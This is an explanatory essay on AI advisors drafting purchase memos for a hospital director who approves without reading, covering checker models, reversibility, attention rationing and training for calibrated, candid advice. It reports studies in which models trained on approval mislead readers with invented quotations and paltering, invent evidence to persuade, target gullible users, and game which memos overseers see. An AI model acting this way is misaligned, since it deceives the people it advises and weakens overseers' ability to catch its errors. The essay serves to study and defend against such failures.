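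A second check fails when both models make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the advisor accepts 10% of false claims and the checker 5%. If their errors are unrelated, 5 of every 1,000 false claims get past both. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to about 25, and the worst case is 50, when the advisor accepts every false claim that the checker accepts.

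Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a checker from another family of models helped little. In one set of tests, which read the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the rate of shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, the rate rose slightly. Using better models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that more accurate models shared more errors. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

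The checker should also work without seeing the advisor's arguments, which might persuade it as they persuade people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the automated check in Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but none of the agent's explanations. It also reports that including the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the check worse at spotting actions the user hadn't authorised. For the pump contract, the checker would get the contract, the price list and the hospital's instructions, but not the memo.

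### Keeping a way out

Some decisions are much easier to undo than others. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exactly restoring what an AI agent has changed. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person responsible must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A signed contract fails the last two. *Task-State Governance* (2026) has a separate category, "compensatable", for actions whose effects remain but can be offset, and warns against interfaces that falsely suggest that everything is reversible.

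A purchase usually belongs in that category, so the cost of cancelling matters. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) proposes asking whether an agent can undo an action within an acceptable budget. Suppose the hospital pays for the pump contract in three equal instalments and could cancel after the first year for a $150,000 fee. If the maker withdrew the pump, the hospital would pay $550,000 instead of $1.2 million. At a 15% chance of withdrawal, the exit clause is worth up to $97,500, so the advisor should ask for one before recommending either contract.

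An exit clause doesn't help if nobody uses it. A director who didn't read the contract won't remember the notice date, and a reminder from the advisor would be another memo the director approves without reading. Reversing a decision can also cause new harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a file to its earlier version erased a colleague's later work. Similarly, a hospital that cancels its maintenance contract may no longer employ anyone who can repair the pumps.

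People also disagree about what counts as reversible. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the draft ratings in *Can You Undo It?*, only 75 matched the reviewer's ratings, and most of the other drafts listed the action as harder to undo. The reviewer had approved most of their own ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions, and may have approved some without reading them.

Splitting a commitment into stages lets the hospital learn more before it commits the rest of the money. For the pump contract, that means renewing one year at a time, which costs $42,000 more on average. If the director approves each renewal without reading it, the hospital pays the higher price and learns nothing from the delay. The advisor should propose each new stage only after a specific check, such as getting a letter from the maker confirming another year of support. The hospital should also count all the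 stages together against its spending limits, or an advisor could avoid review by dividing a large purchase into small ones.

### When a quick approval isn't enough

The hospital could preselect the one-year contract for signers who don't read, but some purchases have no safe default. Suppose the advisor recommends new patient monitors that the supplier won't take back. The memo could end:

> The supplier does not accept returns, so please enter the quantity and the total price to order the monitors.

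A director who doesn't read won't see this either, so the purchasing software has to hold the order until someone enters the figures.

A general approval is easily mistaken for permission to do something drastic. Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated "approval-shaped evidence" as consent to everything the action would do. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a click on "approve" is weak evidence that the director accepts an order the hospital can't return.

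This safeguard takes a little time on each order and could leave the hospital short of monitors if the director is away. The director could also start copying the figures as automatically as they used to click. Confirmation from a second person, such as the head of equipment, would be harder to give by reflex.

The hospital should set a rule in advance for when an approval is too fast to count, and apply it to every order of the same kind. The advisor shouldn't decide this itself, since that would be another private guess about the reader.

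### Rationing the director's attention

Each of these measures works better if the director has fewer memos to read. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent the reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through. This shows that reviewing everything can be less safe than reviewing part of it, though the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers.

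To decide what the director should read, the hospital can rank memos by the expected loss that each minute of reading would prevent:

(1 − p) × L × (gain in catch rate) ÷ minutes

As before, p is the chance that the advice is right and L is the loss if it is wrong. The gain in catch rate is how much more likely the director is to stop a wrong memo after reading it properly. Suppose the director has ten minutes for five memos that would take thirteen minutes to read.

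| Memo | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Gain in catch rate | Minutes to read | Loss prevented per minute | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump maintenance for three years | 15% | $740,000 | 20 points | 4 | $5,550 | Flag |
| Patient monitors, no returns | 10% | $200,000 | 15 points | 3 | $1,000 | Flag |
| New glove supplier, cancel any month | 8% | $10,000 | 50 points | 2 | $200 | Digest |
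| Storage lease, one month's notice | 10% | $9,000 | 30 points | 3 | $90 | Digest |
| Printer paper | 2% | $100 | 50 points | 1 | $1 | No signature |

Reading the two flagged memos takes seven minutes and prevents $25,200 of expected losses, 97% of what reading all five would prevent. If the director instead spent two minutes on each of the five memos, and reading helped in proportion to the time spent, it would prevent about $13,700.

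The glove and storage purchases go ahead immediately, and the director reads a short summary of both in the remaining three minutes. A summary like this suits only decisions the hospital can still reverse. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), a design blog post, likewise reserves live approval for high-stakes actions that nobody can undo. The printer paper falls under a standing rule, which the finance committee would have to authorise because nobody signs for the purchase.

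Perhaps only a few decisions need live approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by AI agents were irreversible. However, a model classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. A purchasing department would probably have a larger share of irreversible actions.

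A memo with a low score can still be risky. Suppose a $900,000 cooling system for a scanner has a 5% chance of being the wrong choice, and six minutes of reading would raise the director's catch rate by only 2 points because the director isn't an engineer. The memo scores $150 a minute, less than the gloves, but the hospital should still send it to an engineer.

The ranking also depends on the advisor's estimate of p. If the advisor wrongly put the chance of withdrawal at 1%, the pump memo's score would fall from $5,550 to $370, and on a day with forty memos the advisor might not flag it. The rule works worst when the advisor is confident but wrong, which is also when it is least likely to catch its own mistake.

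Ranking each memo separately ignores how the memos affect one another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention and proves that no ranking worked out agent by agent is always optimal, because each question delays the others. Its method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, and in simulations its cost was 18% to 31% lower on average than that of three common rules. For the director, the simplest correction is to account for deadlines. If the monitor order closes today and the pump contract has a month to run, the monitors should come first even though they score lower.

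### How oversight wears people down

The job itself may erode the director's ability to catch errors, which rationing treats as fixed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. Someone who approves an agent's work all day gets tired, loses track of what the agent is doing and gradually loses the skills needed to judge it. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success, they may train systems to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

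Mitchell and colleagues propose some design remedies that are close to the rationing rule. These would limit what an agent may do without approval, group related actions for a single review, and let software check whatever needs no judgment. They also suggest asking people for their own view first or questioning their assumptions, although such steps had mixed results in the cognitive forcing experiments. Employers could watch for falling review times and plant known errors, then give reviewers who miss one a break or retraining. Mitchell's team acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully.

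The organisational remedies include breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Mitchell and colleagues also say that reviewers should have expertise in the subject, shouldn't benefit from an approval, and shouldn't face output targets that discourage scrutiny. The hospital could split the forty memos between two people, have the director negotiate one contract a month without the advisor, and stop counting how many memos the director clears. Several of these measures don't depend on the director noticing their own fatigue, which is an advantage over anything written in a memo. But they take staff time, which a hospital that bought the advisor to save time may not want to spend.

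The paper is a review with no new experiment, and some of its evidence comes from students and self-reports. Data on Claude Code users fit its argument only partly. Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. The figures don't measure how much trouble they missed, and people who keep using a tool may differ from those who give it up.

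Rationing could make the loss of skill worse. A director who sees only the two hardest memos each day gets little practice with ordinary ones, and may forget what a normal maintenance contract looks like.

### Who decides what the director sees

An advisor that chooses which memos the director reads gains power over the hospital's decisions. It could get a bad contract through by overstating its confidence or understating the loss, without writing anything persuasive. A cautious default is also a choice, and the hospital bears the harm it causes. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the director would keep formal authority over all forty decisions but lose real authority over most of them.

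Some selection is unavoidable when forty memos arrive and the director has time to read only a few closely. Reading them in order of arrival leaves to chance which ones the director reads while still fresh. So the hospital should ask whether people can control and inspect the selection.

The hospital could start by having the director and the finance committee set the thresholds. They might require a flag on any commitment above $250,000 and decide how much extra the hospital will pay for a safer default. Thresholds based on price or contract length are hard for the advisor to manipulate. Using the score would be more precise, but the advisor supplies most of the numbers that go into it.

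The hospital could also use software that the advisor doesn't control to pick some unflagged memos at random for full reading. If the director reads two of the day's thirty-six unflagged memos, that makes 500 over 250 working days. If 1% of those are wrong and the director catches half of the errors, the director will find two or three a year. That may be enough to expose an advisor that has become careless, and it gives the director practice with ordinary contracts. It offers little protection against a single disastrous memo, which would have a 94% chance of not being picked.

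Finally, the advisor's operator could keep a log of every memo the director didn't see, with its score and the reason for leaving it out. An auditor could compare the scores with what happened later, and the finance committee could trace a bad contract to the rule that let it through. But the log can prevent harm only if someone reads it, and the people best able to judge it already have too much to read.

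Even with these safeguards, the advisor could still influence the rules themselves. The finance committee would probably ask it to recommend the thresholds, and might approve them as quickly as the director approves contracts. Someone would have to work out at least the thresholds without the advisor's help.

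## Training an advisor to write this way

A hospital can instruct its advisor to write better memos, but habits the model acquired in training can make those instructions less effective. Developers form many of those habits through *reinforcement learning*. The model produces many outputs, each output gets a score called a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

The signer's approval is an obvious reward for an advisor, because the purchasing software already records it and collecting it costs nothing.

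### When approval is the reward

Suppose an advisor can write its memos in two styles, and its advice is correct 95% of the time in both. As before, correct advice gains $10,000 and wrong advice loses $100,000.

| | Candid memos | Confident memos |
|---|---|---|
| Director signs good advice | 98% | 100% |
| Director signs bad advice | 60% | 100% |
| Overall approval rate | 96.1% | 100% |
| Value per memo | $6,310 | $4,500 |

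Training on approvals would push the advisor towards the confident style, although each confident memo is worth $1,810 less to the hospital. This can happen without anyone intending it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found this effect with real readers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and then scores the outputs. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer, the same time the director has for a memo, and ten minutes to judge a program.

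| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preference ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the test where approval rose by 9.4. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazier. But the models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective quotations, and to write tangled programs that still passed the tests people tended to try. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model got more answers right and misled people far less often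 when it was wrong. The problem therefore seems to be the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found subtler forms of the problem. Training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%, but it also produced more weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. A pump memo would be paltering if it said the maker fully supports the pump today but left out the risk of withdrawal.

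Ratings from real users can have a similar bias. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude by their "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

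When conversations showed that users had actually acted against their values on the AI's advice, users gave a well below average share of thumbs-up, and many said they regretted what they had done. But when conversations showed that users had adopted false beliefs, users still rated them above average, apparently because they hadn't noticed that the beliefs were false.

These users chose to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The effect on training is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score outputs during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Its scores did little to encourage or discourage such answers. Still, an unread approval is probably a worse reward than a thumbs-up, which at least shows that someone had an opinion of the answer.

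### Turning written principles into examples

Developers can instead train a model on written principles, such as those in Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic researchers introduced a method for this, *constitutional AI*, in 2022. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it. Developers then *fine-tune* the model on the rewritten answers, training it further to imitate them. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the one in each pair that better fits the principles. Developers train a preference model on these choices and use its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. In the original experiments, which used 16 principles, people judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harm.

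Anthropic has used a similar process, *character training*, to instill traits such as curiosity. The model writes messages that would bring out a trait, writes several answers to each message, and ranks its answers by how well they show the trait.

For the pump memo, one principle could be "Open with the fact most likely to change the decision." The method needs few human ratings, and people can read and dispute the principles. But a model that checks memos against this principle may detect only that a memo opens with a doubt, not whether that doubt is the one most likely to change the decision.

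The model may also gradually lose what it learns this way if developers later reward something else. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small models act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to spot. The further a prosecutor moved a simulated juror towards conviction, the higher its reward. With a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

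The researchers then gave the models written guidance on acceptable and unacceptable tactics and fine-tuned them on 614 clean examples. Together, these steps initially reduced the number of unacceptable tactics per case by 16% to 45%, depending on the model and the source of the examples. But the models soon went back to these tactics once training rewarded persuasion. Sometimes a model correctly listed the prohibited tactics in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument anyway. Lowering the reward for each unacceptable tactic a model used worked better. This penalty reduced the tactics by roughly 55% to 72%, although the models became less persuasive than they would have without it.

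In the same way, an advisor trained first on good principles and then on signers' approvals could lose much of what it first learned. The courtroom is an extreme case because the reward was for persuasion itself, but a reward for a signer's approval is not very different.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also reward calibration directly. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures how far stated confidence is from the outcome:

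Brier score = (q − a)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted this score from a simple reward for being right:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Suppose the advisor is right 85% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
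|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.66 |
| 85% | 0.98 | −0.72 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.70 |

The advisor gets the highest average reward by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the advisor reports q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p, where it is p². Since p² grows with p, the advisor also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

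Some scoring rules lack this second property. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest advisor with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19, but it could raise this to zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions, many of which lacked some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They measured the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Ordinary training on correctness left a gap of 37 points, while training with the new reward left a gap of 3. Accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% with ordinary training and 62.1% with the new reward). Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its gap only to 34 points.

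The improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the gap was 21 points with the new reward and 46 with ordinary training. A 21-point gap would be far too large for the pump contract, because the recommendation changes if the chance of withdrawal is 20% instead of 15%.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a further weakness. Models start out stating high confidence almost every time, with fewer than 5% of answers below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so a model that almost never states 60% confidence gets little chance to learn when 60% would be right. Training a model with Damani's reward improved its average calibration, but its stated confidence got no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so it would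 be little help to a director choosing which memos to check. Between an easier and a harder maths test, the model's accuracy fell by 39.1% while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

Wang and colleagues add a step before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is the average of the share of answers that were right and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, each right answer gets a target of 80% and each wrong one 30%. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of answers at each target level, so that it has practised stating low confidence before reinforcement learning begins. Across 16 sets of questions and five training methods, this improved calibration and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

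*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes another attempt, in which a similar reward failed to change a larger model's confidence. The model's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% over 437 training steps, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so the result mainly shows that the method doesn't always work straight away.

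The reward can also reflect how the hospital uses the confidence figure. Suppose an advisor gives a recommendation only when its confidence reaches a threshold t. It earns 1 − t if the recommendation is right and loses t if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves that Damani's reward is twice this score added up over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If bad advice loses ten times what good advice gains, the only threshold that matters is about 91%, where a right recommendation earns 0.09 and a wrong one loses 0.91. Training at that threshold would concentrate on whether a memo is worth sending. But the threshold for the pump contract is about 80%, so an advisor that handles many kinds of purchase needs a reward that covers a range of thresholds.

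### Rewarding what a reader learns

A calibrated percentage helps only if the reader understands the rest of the memo. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores a text by the forecasts a reader makes after reading it.

The researchers started with trivia questions that had known answers and turned each into an open request, such as a request for a paragraph about the topic. A small model, Llama 2 7B, wrote many paragraphs for each request. A stronger model then merged them into one summary that stated confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. For example, if 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, the summary would name that band with about 90% confidence. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model on these summaries.

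In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote a new paragraph without seeing the original question. A simulated reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to that question. The main part of the reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the true answer. If a pump memo led the reader to put the chance of withdrawal at 15%, the advisor would receive −0.16 if the maker kept the pump and −1.90 if the maker withdrew it.

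The trained model was much better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, and at least about as accurate. This also held for science questions and for biographies, which the model hadn't been trained on. Training used only simulated readers, but human readers' forecasts improved too. However, Band and colleagues told readers in the tests to ignore what they already knew about the answer, so the results don't show how a director would combine such a text with their own knowledge.

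The courtroom experiment also used a simulated reader, with very different results. It rewarded moving the juror towards conviction, whether or not the evidence supported it, whereas Band's team rewarded moving the reader towards the truth. A simulated reader makes training cheaper, but it doesn't make the advisor honest unless the reward depends on what is true.

### Asking for ratings after the consequences

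Forecasts suit questions with a clear answer, but people also judge advice by how things turn out. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), raters score advice only after seeing what it led to.

In their main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see every feature, but the customer has to ask. Training works as follows:

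1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
2. Another model simulates the outcome, such as the customer finding that a television lacks the resolution they needed.
3. A simulated rater compares two such conversations, knowing how both turned out, and picks the better one.
4. The chatbot trains on these choices, with 10,000 comparisons for each task.

A rater who hasn't seen the outcome has to predict it, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by sounding optimistic. If the rater sees a simulated outcome instead, the chatbot's message doesn't affect the facts in it, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting them. This advantage remains even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

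Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have seen no difference between a chatbot that helped its customers and one that misled them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, too, only people who learned the right answers rated helpful advisors as more reliable than unhelpful ones.

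Consequences are harder to simulate for the hospital's decision than for the purchase of a television. The chatbot's products had fixed features, but the hospital simulator must forecast whether the maker will withdraw the pump. If it simulated withdrawal in 5% of cases when the true rate was 15%, the advisor would learn to ignore the risk.

Ratings also shrink large differences. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the maker will withdraw the pump. Raters give the three-year contract 5 points if the pump stays and 1 if it is withdrawn, and they give yearly renewal 3 and 5 points for the same outcomes. The long contract averages 3.8 points and yearly renewal 3.6, although yearly renewal would cost $96,000 less on average. When the hospital knows the costs, it should score decisions in dollars.

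### A combined training loop

Parts of these methods could fit together in one procedure. The following is an untested sketch and comes from no published source.

1. Take a past purchase with a known outcome, and give the advisor only the information the hospital had at the time.
2. Let the advisor run its checks, write the memo and propose a default within the hospital's rules.
3. Show the memo to simulated readers. One sees only the first line, one sees the first paragraph, and one sees everything. Another approves without looking.
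4. In some cases, give the readers a fact the advisor doesn't have, such as the sales representative's remark about the pump.
5. Let each reader approve, reject or change the recommendation, and use the known outcome to value the decision in dollars.
6. Subtract the cost of reading time and of the advisor's checks, and train the advisor on the average result.

The reward is

R = Σ wᵢ(Vᵢ − ctᵢ) − k

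For each type of reader i, wᵢ is the share of real signers who read that far, Vᵢ is the value of the decision, and tᵢ is the reading time in minutes. c is the value of a minute, and k is the cost of the advisor's checks.

Suppose, as before, that asking the director about the maker's plans saves $22,200 on average if the director sees the question. The shares of readers below are invented.

| Reader | Share of signers | Saving with the question on page two | Saving with the question in the first line |
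|---|---|---|---|
| Approves without looking | 40% | $0 | $0 |
| Reads the first line | 30% | $0 | $22,200 |
| Reads the first paragraph | 20% | $0 | $22,200 |
| Reads everything | 10% | $22,200 | $22,200 |
| Average | | $2,220 | $13,320 |

Training would therefore favour putting the question first, though no rule requires it. It would favour a good check even more. If an email to the maker settled the question a quarter of the time, the email would be worth about $27,750 even if nobody read the memo.

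The developers could start from a model fine-tuned on written principles and add a Brier penalty for the stated chance of withdrawal. They would also need many cases. At forty memos a day, the hospital produces about 10,000 a year, but many outcomes would be recorded late or never. They could pool records from many hospitals, but would have to exclude cases whose outcomes the model might have learned from news reports in its training data.

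### How the loop could go wrong

The simulated readers may be too good at reading. A language model takes in every word it receives, so training might produce a first line with four figures and two conditions, which a tired director couldn't follow. Developers could reduce this risk by fitting the readers to real approval records, including the mistakes people make with text they have read. But realistic readers don't help if the reward is wrong. In the programming task, the two simple tests that Wen's team used as a reward matched human verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), yet training on them still taught the model to write bad programs that people accepted.

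The advisor might also flag every memo. If the loop scores one memo at a time and values the director's time at $2 a minute, a four-minute flag costs only $8. For a purchase with a 5% chance of losing $100,000, even a small improvement in the catch rate would justify the flag. But the $8 doesn't account for the attention the flag takes from the other thirty-nine memos. Developers should therefore score a whole day of memos together, with a fixed 120 minutes of reading time, so that each new flag leaves less time for the other memos.

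An advisor can also score well by being vague. A penalty for miscalibration doesn't discourage "this contract carries some risk", because the statement is always true. Band and colleagues suggest that their models' accuracy on biographies rose partly because the models made less precise claims, which still counted as correct. Damani's reward would make this worse if the advisor could choose which claim to be scored on. Forecasting at 99% that the pumps will need servicing next year would score about 0.98 on average, while an honest 85% forecast about the maker's plans would score 0.72. The developers should choose the questions and require a number for each. Scoring the reader's decision also helps, because a vague memo doesn't help anyone decide.

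A deliberately weak opposing case is harder to prevent, because scoring the reader's decisions may encourage it. When most advice is right, a strong objection can lose money by leading the reader to reject too much of it. Training could then teach the advisor to drop weak objections, which would be fine, or to keep them to reassure the reader. A penalty for misrepresentation might only partly help. In the courtroom experiment, penalties reduced pressure tactics more than they reduced distortions of the evidence, and a model trained to recognise invented claims almost perfectly still used unacceptable tactics about as often as before.

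A better safeguard might be to have a separate model write the objection and reward it only for improving the reader's decision. Developers could also reverse the recommendation while keeping the same file. If the advisor makes a strong case for yearly renewal when recommending it, but a weak one when recommending a three-year term, it is leaving out arguments it could have used.

The worst failure would be for an advisor to learn to recognise inattentive readers and write differently for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how this can arise. They trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users of a therapy chatbot. Some users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent.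 Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed nothing wrong. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's test scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

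The proposed loop reduces this danger by having the advisor write each memo before a reader is assigned, so the same text has to work for every reader. That protection disappears if the advisor can see the director's name, approval history or current workload, in training or in use. Developers should give this information only to the separate software that schedules the memos. They could also give the advisor the same contract twice, once with a hint that the director reads closely and once with a hint that the director signs everything. They would then compare the recommendations, the stated risks and the checks behind them.

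## Testing whether a way of writing helps

Training can teach an advisor to put the main risk in the first line, but the hospital has to test that format on real signers to find out whether it helps a hurried director decide better. The figures the hospital already collects, such as approval rates and satisfaction scores, are poor measures of decision quality.

### Why approval, agreement and satisfaction mislead

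Suppose a hospital tries two memo formats on 1,000 memos each, and 50 memos in each set are wrong. With the first format, directors reject exactly the 50 wrong memos. With the second, they reject 50 right ones and approve every wrong one. Both formats have an approval rate of 95%. But if approving a right memo gains $10,000 and approving a wrong one loses $100,000, as before, the first format earns the hospital $9.5 million and the second $4 million.

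Measuring agreement with the AI has the same flaw. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight counted how often people changed their first answer after seeing its advice, whether or not the advice was right.

Satisfaction can stay high while results get worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes an experiment in which AI agents bargained on people's behalf. People with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals about as fair (4.06) as people with the stronger model did (4.05). Of the 28 people who had used both, 11 preferred the run with the weaker one. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that some users may like a worse agent because it requires less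 thought. A memo that is easy to skim and approve could appeal to a director for the same reason.

People can also rate an advisor highly without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the split with ChatGPT or another person. They rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but neither kind of advisor changed their decisions.

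### What to measure instead

Better measures would separate a director who catches mistakes from one who approves everything.

| Measure | What it counts | Result for a director who approves everything unread |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of wrong memos the signer stops | 0% |
| Good advice rejected | Share of right memos the signer stops | 0% |
| Gain over the advisor alone | Value of the signer's decisions, minus the value if every memo took effect | $0 |
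| Gain over the signer alone | Value of decisions made with memos, minus the value of decisions made without them | Depends on the advisor |
| Minutes spent | The signer's time per memo | Almost none |

The share of errors a reader catches should be considered together with the share of correct recommendations they object to. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors but also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. In the earlier model of a memo's value, before counting reading time, a director with those rates would gain the hospital $1,250 per memo if the advisor was right 95% of the time, but lose it $100 per memo if the advisor was right 98% of the time.

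A director who rejects a correct memo isn't always making a mistake, though. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a ride to the airport but may still want the agent to check before booking it. The hospital should therefore record why a director sends a memo back.

Comparing the advisor and signer together with each working alone shows whether the hospital needs both. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They conclude that it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, unless people can correct such mistakes.

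A test that measures time should also measure accuracy. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), by a Microsoft employee, tested a Microsoft tool that helps security analysts sort reports of fraudulent emails. Analysts with the tool found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute. An analyst could raise that number by quickly calling every email a threat, so it helps that the paper also reports a 77% improvement in the accuracy of analysts' verdicts.

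### Planting errors in a normal workload

A hospital may not learn about a real mistake for a year, so it can't easily calculate a catch rate from its own records. It can plant known errors instead:

1. Take memos that specialists have verified, and make a copy of each with one serious error, such as last year's price or a missing risk.
2. Ask a few people with plenty of time to confirm that a careful reader could find the error and would agree that it is one.
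3. Assign signers to memo formats at random.
4. Put one altered memo at a random place in each signer's normal queue.
5. If the signer approves it, have the purchasing software block the order. Either way, send the correct memo soon afterwards so that the real purchase isn't late.
6. Compare the formats' catch rates, and how often signers rejected verified memos.

The hospital should test every format with the same mix of planted errors, because the catch rate depends heavily on their size. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest. The mix should also include omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions. Litvak cautions that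 nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, so the hospital should model its own on past purchasing mistakes.

The second step guards against disputable errors. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands. Several commands were controversial because their danger depended on how a player's computer was set up.

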